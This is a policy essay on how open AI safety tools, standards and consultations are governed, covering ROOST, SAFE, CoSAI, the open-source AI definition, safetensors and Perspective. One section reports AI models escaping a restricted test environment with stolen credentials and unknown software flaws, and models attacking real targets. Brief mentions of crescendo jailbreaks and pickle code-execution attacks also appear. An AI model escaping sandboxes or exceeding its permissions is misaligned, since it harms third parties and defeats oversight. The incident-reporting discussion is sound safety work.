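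Published safety results for the best-known models were also sparse then. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for results that model developers or test creators had reported for 24 prominent models on five safety tests. Of the 120 possible results, 17 were for the current version of the model, nine were for an earlier version, and 94 were missing. The 13 open-weight models had only one current result between them. Many tests existed, since Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on the leading models.

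Kaiyom and colleagues then ran all five tests on all 24 models and published the results. Outsiders can fill many of the gaps this way, especially for open-weight models, but they can't supply what only the developer knows, such as the training data or the tests it ran and decided not to publish.

The 2026 counts of popular Hugging Face models and of Chinese releases covered different models, so they can't be used to identify a trend. But model cards with a safety heading are clearly still much more common than model cards that report a safety result.

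Platforms could make missing results more visible. ROOST's moderation tool Coop displays a model card for every outside classifier it supports, and leaves the fields empty if the developer has provided nothing. Hugging Face could do the same for safety classifiers, with fields for the policy version, the test set, recall and the false positive rate. Developers could still leave fields blank, but a customer comparing two classifiers would see which developer had left them blank.

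## Collecting feedback and deciding who settles disagreements

Publishing test results gives outsiders something specific to object to. Most developers of open safety tools invite objections, usually through a public repository where anyone can report a fault or propose new wording. Far fewer explain who decides between conflicting comments, or what a commenter can do if the developer ignores a good one. Developers who don't explain this can collect hundreds of comments and still publish their original text unchanged.

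### What counts as consensus

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define consensus in ISO/IEC Guide 2 as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It also requires an effort to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't require unanimity.

The qualifications exclude some objections. Someone who objects but drops the matter after hearing an explanation hasn't sustained their opposition. A complaint about the layout of a table isn't substantial. One unhappy company may not be an important part of the interests concerned, although somebody has to decide which interests are important. ISO and IEC therefore add a vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter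 of all votes are against. A vote against the draft counts only if it comes with technical reasons. The members are national standards bodies, so a company has to work through the one in its own country.

At the IETF, the chair of a working group decides whether a draft has rough consensus. In RFC 7282, an IETF document from 2014, Pete Resnick argued that the chair should judge this by whether the group has addressed every objection, not by counting supporters. In his view, the group can address an objection without changing the draft, provided it understands the objection, considers it seriously and has a good reason for leaving the draft as it is.

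Resnick argued that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. He also argued that a group might have rough consensus with five in favour and a hundred against, if the hundred are repeating an objection that the group has already answered. IETF meetings sometimes gauge opinion by asking people to hum for the option they prefer, which gives the chair a general impression without a count. Resnick recommended using the hum to find out what people object to, and then discussing those objections.

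This gives the chair a lot of power, so the IETF lets participants appeal, first to the area director who oversees the group, then to the IETF's steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board. RFC 7282 describes good practice and doesn't bind chairs.

### Forty comments in favour and one objection

Suppose a steward publishes a draft format for recording a classifier's decisions, with 1 for text that violates the policy and 0 for text that doesn't. Forty people comment that the format is simple and they would happily use it. One engineer, who gets no reply, writes that her software also records 0 when the classifier crashes or takes too long, so a harmful message that the classifier never processed looks the same as one it classified as allowed.

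Of the forty comments on the draft, 39 are favourable, but none deals with the problem that a service records messages as safe when its classifier fails to check them. If a service handles a million messages a day and its classifier fails on 0.5% of them, it will record 5,000 unchecked messages as safe every day. Whether the steward can adopt the draft depends on the steward's rule for approving drafts.

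| Rule | Nobody has answered the objection | The group gives a reasoned answer, but the engineer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Adopt | Adopt |
| Unanimity | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |
| ISO/IEC definition | No consensus yet | Consensus, unless she speaks for an important interest |
| Rough consensus | No consensus yet | Consensus, if the chair finds the answer adequate |
| Steward's discretion | The steward chooses | The steward chooses |

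The easiest solution is to accommodate her by adding a third value for "not checked". The group could instead answer that applications should log failures separately, and that a third value would break software people already use. If the chair finds this convincing, the engineer can't block the draft on her own. Under the ISO/IEC definition, it would matter whether she was alone or whether, say, most small hosting companies had the same problem and kept objecting.

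Suppose that 30 of the 40 supporters work for the steward's commercial partners. They would decide a majority vote but make almost no difference under rough consensus, because additional support doesn't answer the objection. This is a strong reason to prefer rough consensus when anyone can comment, since people can easily recruit friends to an online vote.

Rough consensus requires a fair chair. It gives critics little protection if the steward's own employee decides whether the steward has answered them. In Farrell and Simcoe's economic model of committees, even a neutral party who knew nothing about the proposals could improve on waiting for one side to give in. A real chair will know something about classifiers, so a steward should be able to do at least as well by choosing a chair from an organisation with no stake in the draft.

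The rule works less well for disputes about what a service should allow, because the chair has no good basis for declaring that one side has answered the other. On such questions, the steward will often do better to let adopters choose, as MLCommons does with its optional categories.

### ROOST and its Model Community

ROOST launched in February 2025 as a non-profit for open safety tools, with OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox among its founding partners. It later set up the ROOST Model Community with Hugging Face to bring developers of open safety models together with professional content moderators. Members share work and report problems in a GitHub repository and talk in a Discord channel.

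The community's first big project was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that applies whatever policy the user supplies. Before releasing it in October 2025, OpenAI had ROOST, Discord, the moderation company SafetyKit and the consultancy Tomoro test it. ROOST also advised on what developers needed and helped with the documentation. This was sensible because testers who moderate real content can find faults that a public benchmark would miss, and OpenAI could still fix them before anyone downloaded the weights. But OpenAI picked the testers, and two of the four already had ties to OpenAI through ROOST. OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't list the faults they found or what OpenAI changed in response.

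The community opened up further on 8 December, when ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held a hackathon in San Francisco, which Chang, Jernite and Shen describe in *Open Collaboration in Action*. The event drew 75 participants from companies, universities and non-profits, and OpenAI offered selected participants up to $50,000 in credits for its models. The organisers suggested three kinds of project: writing and refining policies, testing models, and building applications.

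Several of the projects could have led to changes in the model or its documentation. One team gave gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without a policy to see which ones it accepted by default. A strong default might influence borderline decisions, which would be a problem for a classifier that is supposed to apply the user's rules. Another team wrote policies and prompts in languages other than English for use in humanitarian aid. Some participants tried crescendo attacks, in which the attacker starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates. Others built an assistant for staff who handle appeals against moderation decisions.

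Chang and colleagues link to some of this work but don't identify any change that OpenAI made because of it, which isn't surprising because they were writing only a week after the event. A team that finds a weakness in another language can report it to OpenAI and fine-tune its own copy of the model, but only OpenAI can decide whether to fix the weakness in the next official version.

A written policy is easier for outsiders to change than a model. The safety policies for teenagers that OpenAI released through the community in March 2026 cover six subjects: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI invited people to comment on the policies, translate them and contribute new ones in the repository. Common Sense Media, which advises families on media, and everyone.ai, which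 studies how AI affects children, had already helped OpenAI decide what to cover, structure the prompts and refine the borderline cases.

everyone.ai then wrote a policy of its own, on chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much or to treat them as an exclusive friend. This is the clearest outside contribution that OpenAI describes, but it added a subject and didn't amend any of OpenAI's six policies. No change to gpt-oss-safeguard or to the six policies can be traced to a public comment in OpenAI's or ROOST's announcements. Such changes may exist, but a commenter who wants to know whether commenting is worthwhile has no example to look at.

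After outsiders reviewed its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI described the changes it made in response and explained why it rejected some of their recommendations. A similar log for the teen policies would need only four columns: the comment, the decision, the reason, and the version that contains the change.

OpenAI's announcement of the teen policies also gives no rule for deciding on amendments. Suppose one contributor wants the policy on dangerous activities to flag every video of skateboarding without a helmet, and another wants to allow ordinary sports. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt the policies, so each contributor can publish a separate version and each service can choose between them. Separate versions are fine if the repository is a library, whose maintainers mainly need to keep out bad or mislabelled entries. If OpenAI wants the "shared foundation" it mentions, somebody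 has to decide which version goes into the main text. ROOST would be a better choice than OpenAI, provided its funders don't get a veto.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFE

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a restricted environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers. Six days later, NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. On 31 July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes these events and reports that the alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its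 first week.

Members have contributed many open tools for protecting AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists, among others, Microsoft's PyRIT, which automates attacks on models, and Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. An alliance can collect tools like these without a way to settle disagreements, because each member still makes the decisions about its own tool. It needs a way to settle them when it asks all its members to accept the same duties.

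A request for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) was published on 4 August. It is a draft, unlike an IETF RFC, which is a finished document. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote it. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

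Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes which incidents members would have to report, including an AI system accessing another organisation's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would have to report an incident even if everyone had believed the target was simulated. They would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts, the agent's tool use, and its permissions.

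Suppose a company discovers on Monday 5 October that its agent has broken into a supplier's server and may have exposed customers' data. If every deadline runs from the discovery, the company would have to do the following.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the supplier | As soon as possible | – |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 8 October |
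| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days | 9 October |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | 4 November |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 3 January |

Cybersecurity Dive, which reported the 72-hour limit, also reports that publication after 30 days would be subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. That exception will probably cause the most argument. A company's lawyers can nearly always find a legal reason to wait, so the draft needs somebody other than the company to decide whether the reason is good enough. The shorter deadlines should be easier to accept because large companies already know them. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report many breaches to the authorities, and US securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after judging it material.

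Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes proposed incident reviews that would cover much more than the model, including whether a cloud, testing or data supplier had undermined a safeguard the company relied on. For unauthorised access to real systems, SAFE might recommend blocking an agent's network connections by default and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear. These recommendations are specific enough for outsiders to test, so disputes about them should be easier to settle than disputes about definitions of harm.

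#### The comparison with aviation

The alliance modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that the flight recorder would be the harness, the software that surrounds a model and has access to everything an agent does.

SAFE combines two parts of aviation safety. NASA's reporting system is voluntary, relies mainly on people's written accounts, and covers mistakes and near misses. Government investigators use flight recorders after accidents, whether or not the airline wants an investigation. SAFE would ask companies to volunteer the kind of detailed evidence that airlines have to hand over.

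NASA's system also gives people a reason to report. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the US aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. SAFE has no such protection (a "safe harbour"). A company that reports a serious incident creates a record that could be used against it in a lawsuit, and a private alliance can't promise that a court or regulator will ignore it. Governments would take part in SAFE as "non-controlling observers", so members will also want to know whether a regulator's observer can read their confidential reports.

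If an honest report saves other members $5 million by preventing attacks but exposes the reporting company to $1 million in expected legal costs, reporting benefits the group but leaves the company worse off. The company may still report if it expects to learn as much from other members' reports and would lose access to them by keeping quiet. The alliance is counting on something like this, since security companies already exchange information about attacks. But an attack by a company's own agent is more embarrassing to disclose than one by an outsider.

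#### Who controls it

NVIDIA's central role was a weakness from the start. Commentators worried about one company largely directing an effort that needed its competitors' cooperation. NVIDIA also used the launch announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, to urge governments not to place blanket restrictions on open frontier models. A company could reasonably want to share incident reports without supporting that position, which gives it a reason to stay out of the alliance.

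The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, on 2 September. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* puts this about five weeks after the launch. The move was a fairly small change, because the foundation had been one of the alliance's first partners and had already published the draft of SAFE. NVIDIA no longer runs the organisation, but a neutral host doesn't guarantee neutral decisions, because one company's employees can still write most of the text and chair the meetings. Limiting the number of seats each company holds would be stronger protection.

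The Linux Foundation recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings, and that the same procedures apply to open and proprietary systems. It told people they could comment on the draft by opening issues or proposing edits on GitHub, but it didn't explain in its announcement who will decide which edits to accept. Its recommendation about control of SAFE's future findings doesn't settle disagreements over the current draft, such as whether four business days is too short.

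The largest gap is in membership. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that preceded SAFE, were not members in August and were still absent when the alliance moved in September. Google was not a member in August either. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" on the proposal. That is weak evidence of consensus a week after publication, because the companies most likely to object to the reporting duties hadn't signed up for them.

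In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance had a new host by then but had not announced an adopted version, so the deadlines were still proposals. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* describes the alliance's aim as establishing a definition of safe AI use from within the industry. A definition established without the leading closed developers would represent only part of the industry.

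### A route to formal standards

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has nearly the opposite strengths to the newer alliance. It began in July 2024 with founding sponsors including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, so it has the three developers that the newer alliance lacks. OASIS Open, a technical standards organisation, hosts it. CoSAI's working groups produce guidance on subjects such as AI supply chain security and agent design.

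CoSAI's contributors sign an agreement that licenses their work on stated terms, which can determine whether a document becomes a standard. Suppose an engineer suggests a method in a public comment and the steward copies it into the text. Years later, a standards body wants to adopt the document. If the engineer's employer has a patent on the method and never agreed to license it, every company that follows the standard could owe the employer money. The body would have to negotiate with the employer or remove the method. This problem is much less likely if all contributors license their work from the start.

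OASIS normally approves a specification only if at least two thirds of the eligible voters support it and no more than a quarter oppose it. Approved standards can then go to international bodies, which is how OpenDocument, a file format for text documents and spreadsheets, became an ISO/IEC standard in 2006. Commenters therefore know in advance who will vote, how many votes a proposal needs and where it could go next.

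OASIS's procedure takes time, and the sponsors with votes are mostly large companies. A voting threshold can also hide a good objection, as the 40 favourable comments did, unless the group has to reply to the objection first. The procedure doesn't automatically turn CoSAI's guidance into standards, and most organisations that use the guidance will treat it as free advice.

CoSAI had also published a framework for responding to AI incidents before the alliance proposed SAFE. The two could complement each other, since one covers how a company handles an incident and the other covers whom it informs, but they could also define an incident differently. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that students who ask which AI security framework to follow already get different answers from sources they respect. In April 2026, SANS joined CoSAI, the US standards agency NIST, the security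 organisation OWASP and others in a forum called MOSAIC to coordinate their frameworks. It would make sense for the alliance, which didn't exist then, to take SAFE's definitions to MOSAIC before members build reporting systems around them.

### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative consulted far more widely on its definition of open-source AI than most AI companies do on their safety policies. It spent over two years running a public forum, regular online meetings and workshops in several countries. In early 2024, four groups of volunteers examined the language models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, and the image-analysis library OpenCV. They voted on which components a person needs in order to use, study, modify and share each system. Training data ranked around the middle, below the code and weights. The Initiative's board approved version 1.0 of the definition in October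 2024.

The main dispute was over whether developers should have to release that data. Supporters of a strict rule compare a model's weights to a compiled program, which people can run but can't easily read, and the data and training code to its source code. Without the data, an outsider can't look for poisoned or biased examples or retrain the model without them. If the only copy of the data is private, even a good description won't let anyone else build the "substantially equivalent" system that the definition is meant to allow.

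The Initiative replied that the law often prevents developers from releasing all their training data. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but never to publish them. In some countries, a developer may copy web pages for training but may not redistribute them. People can also usefully modify a model by fine-tuning it on their own data, which has no close parallel in compiled software. The Initiative feared that a rule requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to a niche.

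Both sides have a point, but for safety research the critics' argument is stronger than the Initiative acknowledged. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained without text on biological threats, required control over every document in the training set. Someone with only the weights and a description couldn't have run it. But the fine-tuning that people most often use to make a model safer doesn't need the original training data.

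Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI endorsed the result. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, was among those who rejected it as too lenient. The Free Software Foundation, which has promoted users' freedom to study and change software since the 1980s, said that a machine-learning application isn't free unless its training data is free too. Meta, by contrast, objected that there was no single definition of open-source AI and continued to call its Llama models open source, although their licence restricts some uses.

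This was probably not consensus by the ISO/IEC definition. The objection about data was substantial, its supporters sustained it until the process ended and afterwards, and long-standing free-software organisations are surely an important part of the interests concerned. The answer is less clear by Resnick's standard. A chair could have found that the Initiative had addressed the objection, because it considered it for months and gave reasons for rejecting it. But a chair could also have found that the Initiative never explained how anyone would rebuild a model from a description of private data. Meta's objection is easier to dismiss, because restrictions on use had been incompatible with the Initiative's definition of open-source software since 1998.

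Kuhn and Richard Fontana, a lawyer who also opposed the definition, then ran for the Initiative's board in early 2025. The Initiative excluded both from the results because they had altered an agreement that candidates had to sign. It may have applied its rules correctly, but critics who had lost the argument over the definition now had reason to doubt that they could ever change it.

The dispute may not be the main reason the definition has had so little adoption, since RedMonk mostly blames the lack of competitive models that meet it. The Initiative might have avoided part of the conflict by giving open-source systems with and without open data separate names, as the G7 does. Each side gets a name for what it values, and developers can see what they would have to publish to qualify. This wouldn't have satisfied people who think a model without open data shouldn't be called open source at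 all, but it would have given them a label to promote.

### Recognising a consultation that will fail

Before spending time on a draft, a potential commenter can ask the steward who decides if two good comments conflict. If the steward can't answer, the draft has no decision rule. A short rule would be enough for most safety tools. For example, an editor could reply to every technical objection within 30 days. Three people from different organisations, at most one of them from the steward, could judge whether each reply was adequate, and a commenter could ask them once to reconsider. The steward should publish the rule before the comments arrive, because afterwards everyone will know which side the rule favours.

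Readers should also check where the comments come from. Suppose a steward accepts 12 of 40 comments from partners and one of ten from outsiders. The gap between 30% and 10% could reflect favoritism, but with so few outside comments it could easily be due to chance or a difference in quality. A reader would have to look at the nine rejected outside comments and the reasons for rejecting them. If there are no outside comments, the steward should ask for some directly. It could pay a few independent reviewers, because a small charity that works with abused teenagers may know more about a policy's flaws than any of the partners but have no staff to spare for commenting on GitHub.

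A veto held by one company isn't always a problem. OpenAI has to decide what goes into the next gpt-oss-safeguard, since only OpenAI can train it. Outsiders are reasonably well protected if the licence lets them publish a modified version and the steward links to it. A veto does more damage when it covers a text that competitors are supposed to share, such as a hazard list or a reporting duty. Such control is easier to give up early. NVIDIA handed over its alliance after five weeks, when few companies could have built anything on SAFE. Had it waited two years, some members would have depended on the existing arrangement and resisted the change.

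Finally, before adopting a text, a steward can publish a near-final draft and ask each major participant whether they will use it and, if not, what would have to change. The free-software groups and Meta had made their positions fairly clear before October 2024, so the Open Source Initiative would probably have learned from such a poll that it was about to lose the support of both. It could then have adopted the text anyway, published it as an experiment, or split it into two labels. Any of these can be reasonable, but a steward that adopts a text despite known refusals shouldn't describe it as the community's consensus.

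## Getting a release adopted and checking whether a standard has formed

A steward can answer every comment on a draft and still find that few people use the result. Before a company builds a product on someone else's classifier, its lawyers have to accept the licence and its engineers have to connect the classifier to the company's software. The company also needs some confidence that someone will still maintain the classifier in a few years.

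### Who may use it

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3Guard. Mistral also chose Apache 2.0 for Shieldstral, according to SecurityBrief US. *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, a Hugging Face post about gpt-oss-safeguard, says anyone may inspect, adapt and deploy the model freely. Meta writes its own licences, and its *Llama Guard 4 12B* page reproduces the one for Llama 4.

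| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 Community License |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted users | Anyone | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| Permitted purposes | Any | Those that Meta's acceptable use policy allows |
| Credit | Keep existing notices and mark changed files | Display "Built with Llama" and keep Meta's notice |
| Names of new models | No rule | Must start with "Llama" if the developer used Llama or its outputs to make them |
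| Effect of suing | Patent rights end for anyone who claims in court that the software infringes a patent | All rights end for anyone who claims in court that Llama infringes their intellectual property |

Most companies could accept Meta's terms, but two of the terms make it harder for Llama Guard to become a standard. The user limit affects the largest platforms, whose adoption would do the most to help a shared tool reach critical mass. Meta counts only the users a company had in the month before Llama 4 came out, so the limit doesn't affect companies that grew later. The naming rule affects developers who want to train classifiers on Llama Guard's decisions. A developer that trains a new classifier on a million messages labeled by Llama Guard 4 can publish it only under a name such as "Llama Filter". A competitor of Meta would probably get its labels elsewhere, so Meta's definitions would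 spread less.

The terms also apply to classifiers built on Llama Guard. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), a survey of open safety tools, lists NVIDIA's Aegis, one such classifier, under the Llama licence and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails under Apache 2.0.

The Llama 4 licence creates a bigger problem for European companies. It incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy, which is reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences. Under the policy, individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there have no right to use Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text). Meta offers Llama Guard 4 under this licence and describes it as "natively multimodal". Read literally, the terms give a company based in Munich no right to run Llama Guard 4, even just to check text.

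Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains some of the consequences. A company based in Chicago may have its engineers in Munich work with the model and sell German customers a product containing it, but a subsidiary based in Munich may not take part in that work. The restriction doesn't affect people who only use the finished product. It covers only the EU, so it doesn't apply to companies based in Britain or Switzerland.

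The Munich company could use the text-only Llama Guard 3 or an Apache-licensed classifier instead. But however good its categories are, a tool that companies in 27 countries can't legally run is a poor candidate for a common standard.

### Connecting it to other software

Classifiers take different inputs and return different outputs, so an engineer who replaces one with another normally has to rewrite some code. Any-guardrail, a free software library from Mozilla.ai, removes much of this work by giving many classifiers the same interface. The library converts the application's text into the format the chosen classifier requires, then converts the classifier's output into a standard record. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, the record's main fields are a true-or-false verdict, the violated categories, an explanation and a score.

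If Llama Guard 3 outputs "unsafe" and "S1", the application receives a verdict of false (not valid) and the category "Violent Crimes". Developers can switch to another supported classifier without adapting the application to a new output format. The tool is what economists call a converter, and Mozilla.ai could build it without asking Meta or anyone else to change their software.

The library also shows what converters leave out. It returns no score for Llama Guard, so users can't adjust the threshold. It doesn't support Llama Guard 4, partly because that model needs image-processing software that the library doesn't include. And the same verdict of false still reflects different policies, Google's for ShieldGemma and Meta's for Llama Guard.

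ROOST's review tool, Coop, helps sites handle the content that detectors flag. For example, a photo-sharing site with three employees that gets a new detector for child sexual abuse material also needs somewhere to review flagged images, a record of each decision, a way to handle appeals and a connection for reporting to NCMEC. ROOST describes Coop as the only free tool that provides both the review and the reporting. It works with hash matching, Google's Content Safety API and OpenAI's new classifier, and a site can run it on its own servers.

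Once the site has installed Coop, each additional detector takes much less work to add. The site's reviewers can also compare the detectors on the same images and stop using one that produces mostly false alarms. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists some larger services, Bluesky, Discord and Matrix, as users of Osprey, another ROOST tool, which applies a service's own rules to activity as it happens. These services share a tool, but their rules can be completely different.

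### How safetensors became a default

The clearest success in open AI safety is a file format, safetensors. A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, which developers save in a file when they share the model. For years, most people who used PyTorch, a popular library for building models, saved them with pickle, a general tool for saving data in Python. A pickle file can contain code that runs when someone opens it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian et al., 2025) shows how an attacker can hide a command in a model file to delete everything on the user's machine.

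Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name and type of each block of numbers, and then the numbers. The format has no place for instructions, so a program that reads the file correctly won't run any code from it.

Hugging Face and two other developers of open models, EleutherAI and Stability AI, then paid for an outside audit of safetensors. The security company Trail of Bits put two weeks of work into it. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) give the full results in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* summarises them. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but they found that the specification was imprecise in places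 and that missing checks allowed "polyglot" files, which different programs can read as different formats. The developers fixed both problems and published the whole report.

Hugging Face started making the format a default only after the audit. Its Transformers library, which many developers use to load and save models, already gave priority to safetensors files if the user had installed the necessary software. Hugging Face now began installing that software automatically. It planned to make safetensors the default for saving models a few months later, to give users time to update older copies of the library.

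Hugging Face had to persuade owners of existing models separately. It offered a tool that converted a model and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept with a click. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these proposals. By August 2024, owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% unanswered, though acceptance rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Owners who discussed a proposal mostly wanted to check that the converted model still worked. Some had received corrupted files.

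Casey and colleagues also examined 1,032 models that predated safetensors and whose owners had updated them in 2024. About 96% of the changes that added a safetensors file came from the conversion tool. Nearly all the owners who used the tool kept the old file. Switching therefore took almost no effort, because older software still worked, but anyone who opened the old file still faced the original danger.

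Adoption was easier for new models, because developers who keep the default settings save them in the safetensors format automatically. By April 2026, safetensors was the default for sharing models on Hugging Face's site and elsewhere, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). That month, the company transferred the repository, the trademark and control of the project to the Linux Foundation. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the work day to day and sit on the steering committee, and a written procedure now sets out how outsiders can become maintainers.

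Agreement was unusually easy here, thanks to advantages that the steward of a hazard list usually doesn't have. Few developers care much how a header looks, so nobody gave up much by accepting Hugging Face's design. Developers also benefited from the format even if nobody else adopted it, because files loaded much faster. One developer in Casey and colleagues' study said the point of using it was speed more than security. An auditor could test the central safety claim without first settling any question of values. Hugging Face also controlled both the main site for sharing models and a leading library for loading them.

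### Downloads and actual use

In December 2025, the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a Falconsai classifier that detects sexual content in images. Chang and colleagues reported that it had 90.5 million downloads a month. They reported more than 40,000 downloads for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI had released six weeks earlier. Meta's page for Llama Guard 4 has shown 76,428 downloads in a month.

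These download counts are a poor measure of how many organisations use each classifier. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and a single company can make many requests. If its test system starts 1,000 new machines a day and each downloads the classifier, the company adds 30,000 downloads a month. Another company might download the classifier once and run it on a billion messages.

Download counts are even weaker evidence of a shared policy. Falconsai's classifier labels images as normal or "not safe for work", and the user decides what to do with the label. An art gallery might ignore most of its flags on paintings, a dating service might blur the image, and a children's game might ban the user. All three would count towards the 90.5 million downloads, even though they apply different policies to the same labels.

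The most useful figure would be the share of open-source applications that run a safety classifier, but nobody seems to have published it. A researcher could estimate it with a method like that of Casey and colleagues, who examined the history of public repositories. The researcher would take a random sample of chatbot applications, search their code for classifiers, and check whether each application does anything when the classifier flags a message and whether the developer kept the default categories. This would miss private applications, but it would be much better evidence than a download count.

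Perspective, an older tool, has had something closer to this kind of study. It is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. They set aside 18 general critiques and sorted the other 223 papers by what their researchers had done.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
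|---|---|
| Testing or comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Grading or attacking language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

In 140 of the papers, researchers used Perspective as a measuring tool and did not study Perspective itself, which is good evidence of a de facto standard. Hartmann and colleagues also show that researchers agreed little on what the toxicity score meant. Some used it to measure hate speech or political incivility, which are different things.

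### When the steward leaves

Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Researchers who relied on Perspective couldn't keep a copy of the model, and Jigsaw retrained it from time to time without giving each version a number that users could request. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a common test set, with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark also changed. A language model could therefore appear to become safer because Jigsaw had changed the classifier.

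After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts so that developers of a replacement can at least compare their results with Perspective's. They also ask Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave annotators.

Published data can preserve a standard, including its faults, after the standard's maintainer leaves. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, for example, will probably outlast its service. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published for competitions, so anyone who switches to it keeps much of the old definition, including its tendency to treat profanity as toxic whatever the speaker meant.

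Meta can't switch off copies of Llama Guard that people have downloaded, but it may stop improving the model. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta moved away from its open-weight strategy in 2026 with Muse Spark, a closed model. Meta's developer site still links to its protection tools, but it now lists the Muse models ahead of Llama, and the newest Llama model there is Llama 4, from April 2025. This doesn't prove that Meta has abandoned Llama Guard, but a company choosing a classifier today should still ask who would update it to recognise new slang and evasions. Outsiders may fine-tune it under Meta's licence, but unless someone else takes over maintaining it, they could end up with many incompatible versions.

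Software can also remain easy to install after its maintainers stop updating it, and a download count would not reveal the change. In July 2026, the maintainers of LLM Guard, an open-source library of filters unrelated to Llama Guard, made its repository read-only. *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a guide from the software company Grepture, notes that the installation command still works but nobody will fix new faults.

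A steward can leave without causing this damage. Meta created Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, and transferred it to MLCommons in 2022. Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the Linux Foundation while its own staff were still working on the project, which gives the foundation time to recruit maintainers from elsewhere. Hartmann and colleagues recommend spreading funding across institutions so that losing one funder slows the work but doesn't end it. A company that wants others to depend on its classifier could promise to release the training data, or hand the project to a named organisation, if it stops maintaining the classifier.

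### Five tests of a standard

Because downloads reveal so little, someone who wants to know whether a standard has formed should look for evidence that is harder to produce by accident. Five tests are useful:

1. Have people outside the original organisation built something that follows the standard, working from its published description? If not, the standard may really be one company's product.
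2. Have outsiders tested it and published the results?
3. Do people get it by default, without having to look for it?
4. Has it survived the departure of the organisation or people who created it?
5. Does a law, official code or purchasing rule refer to it?

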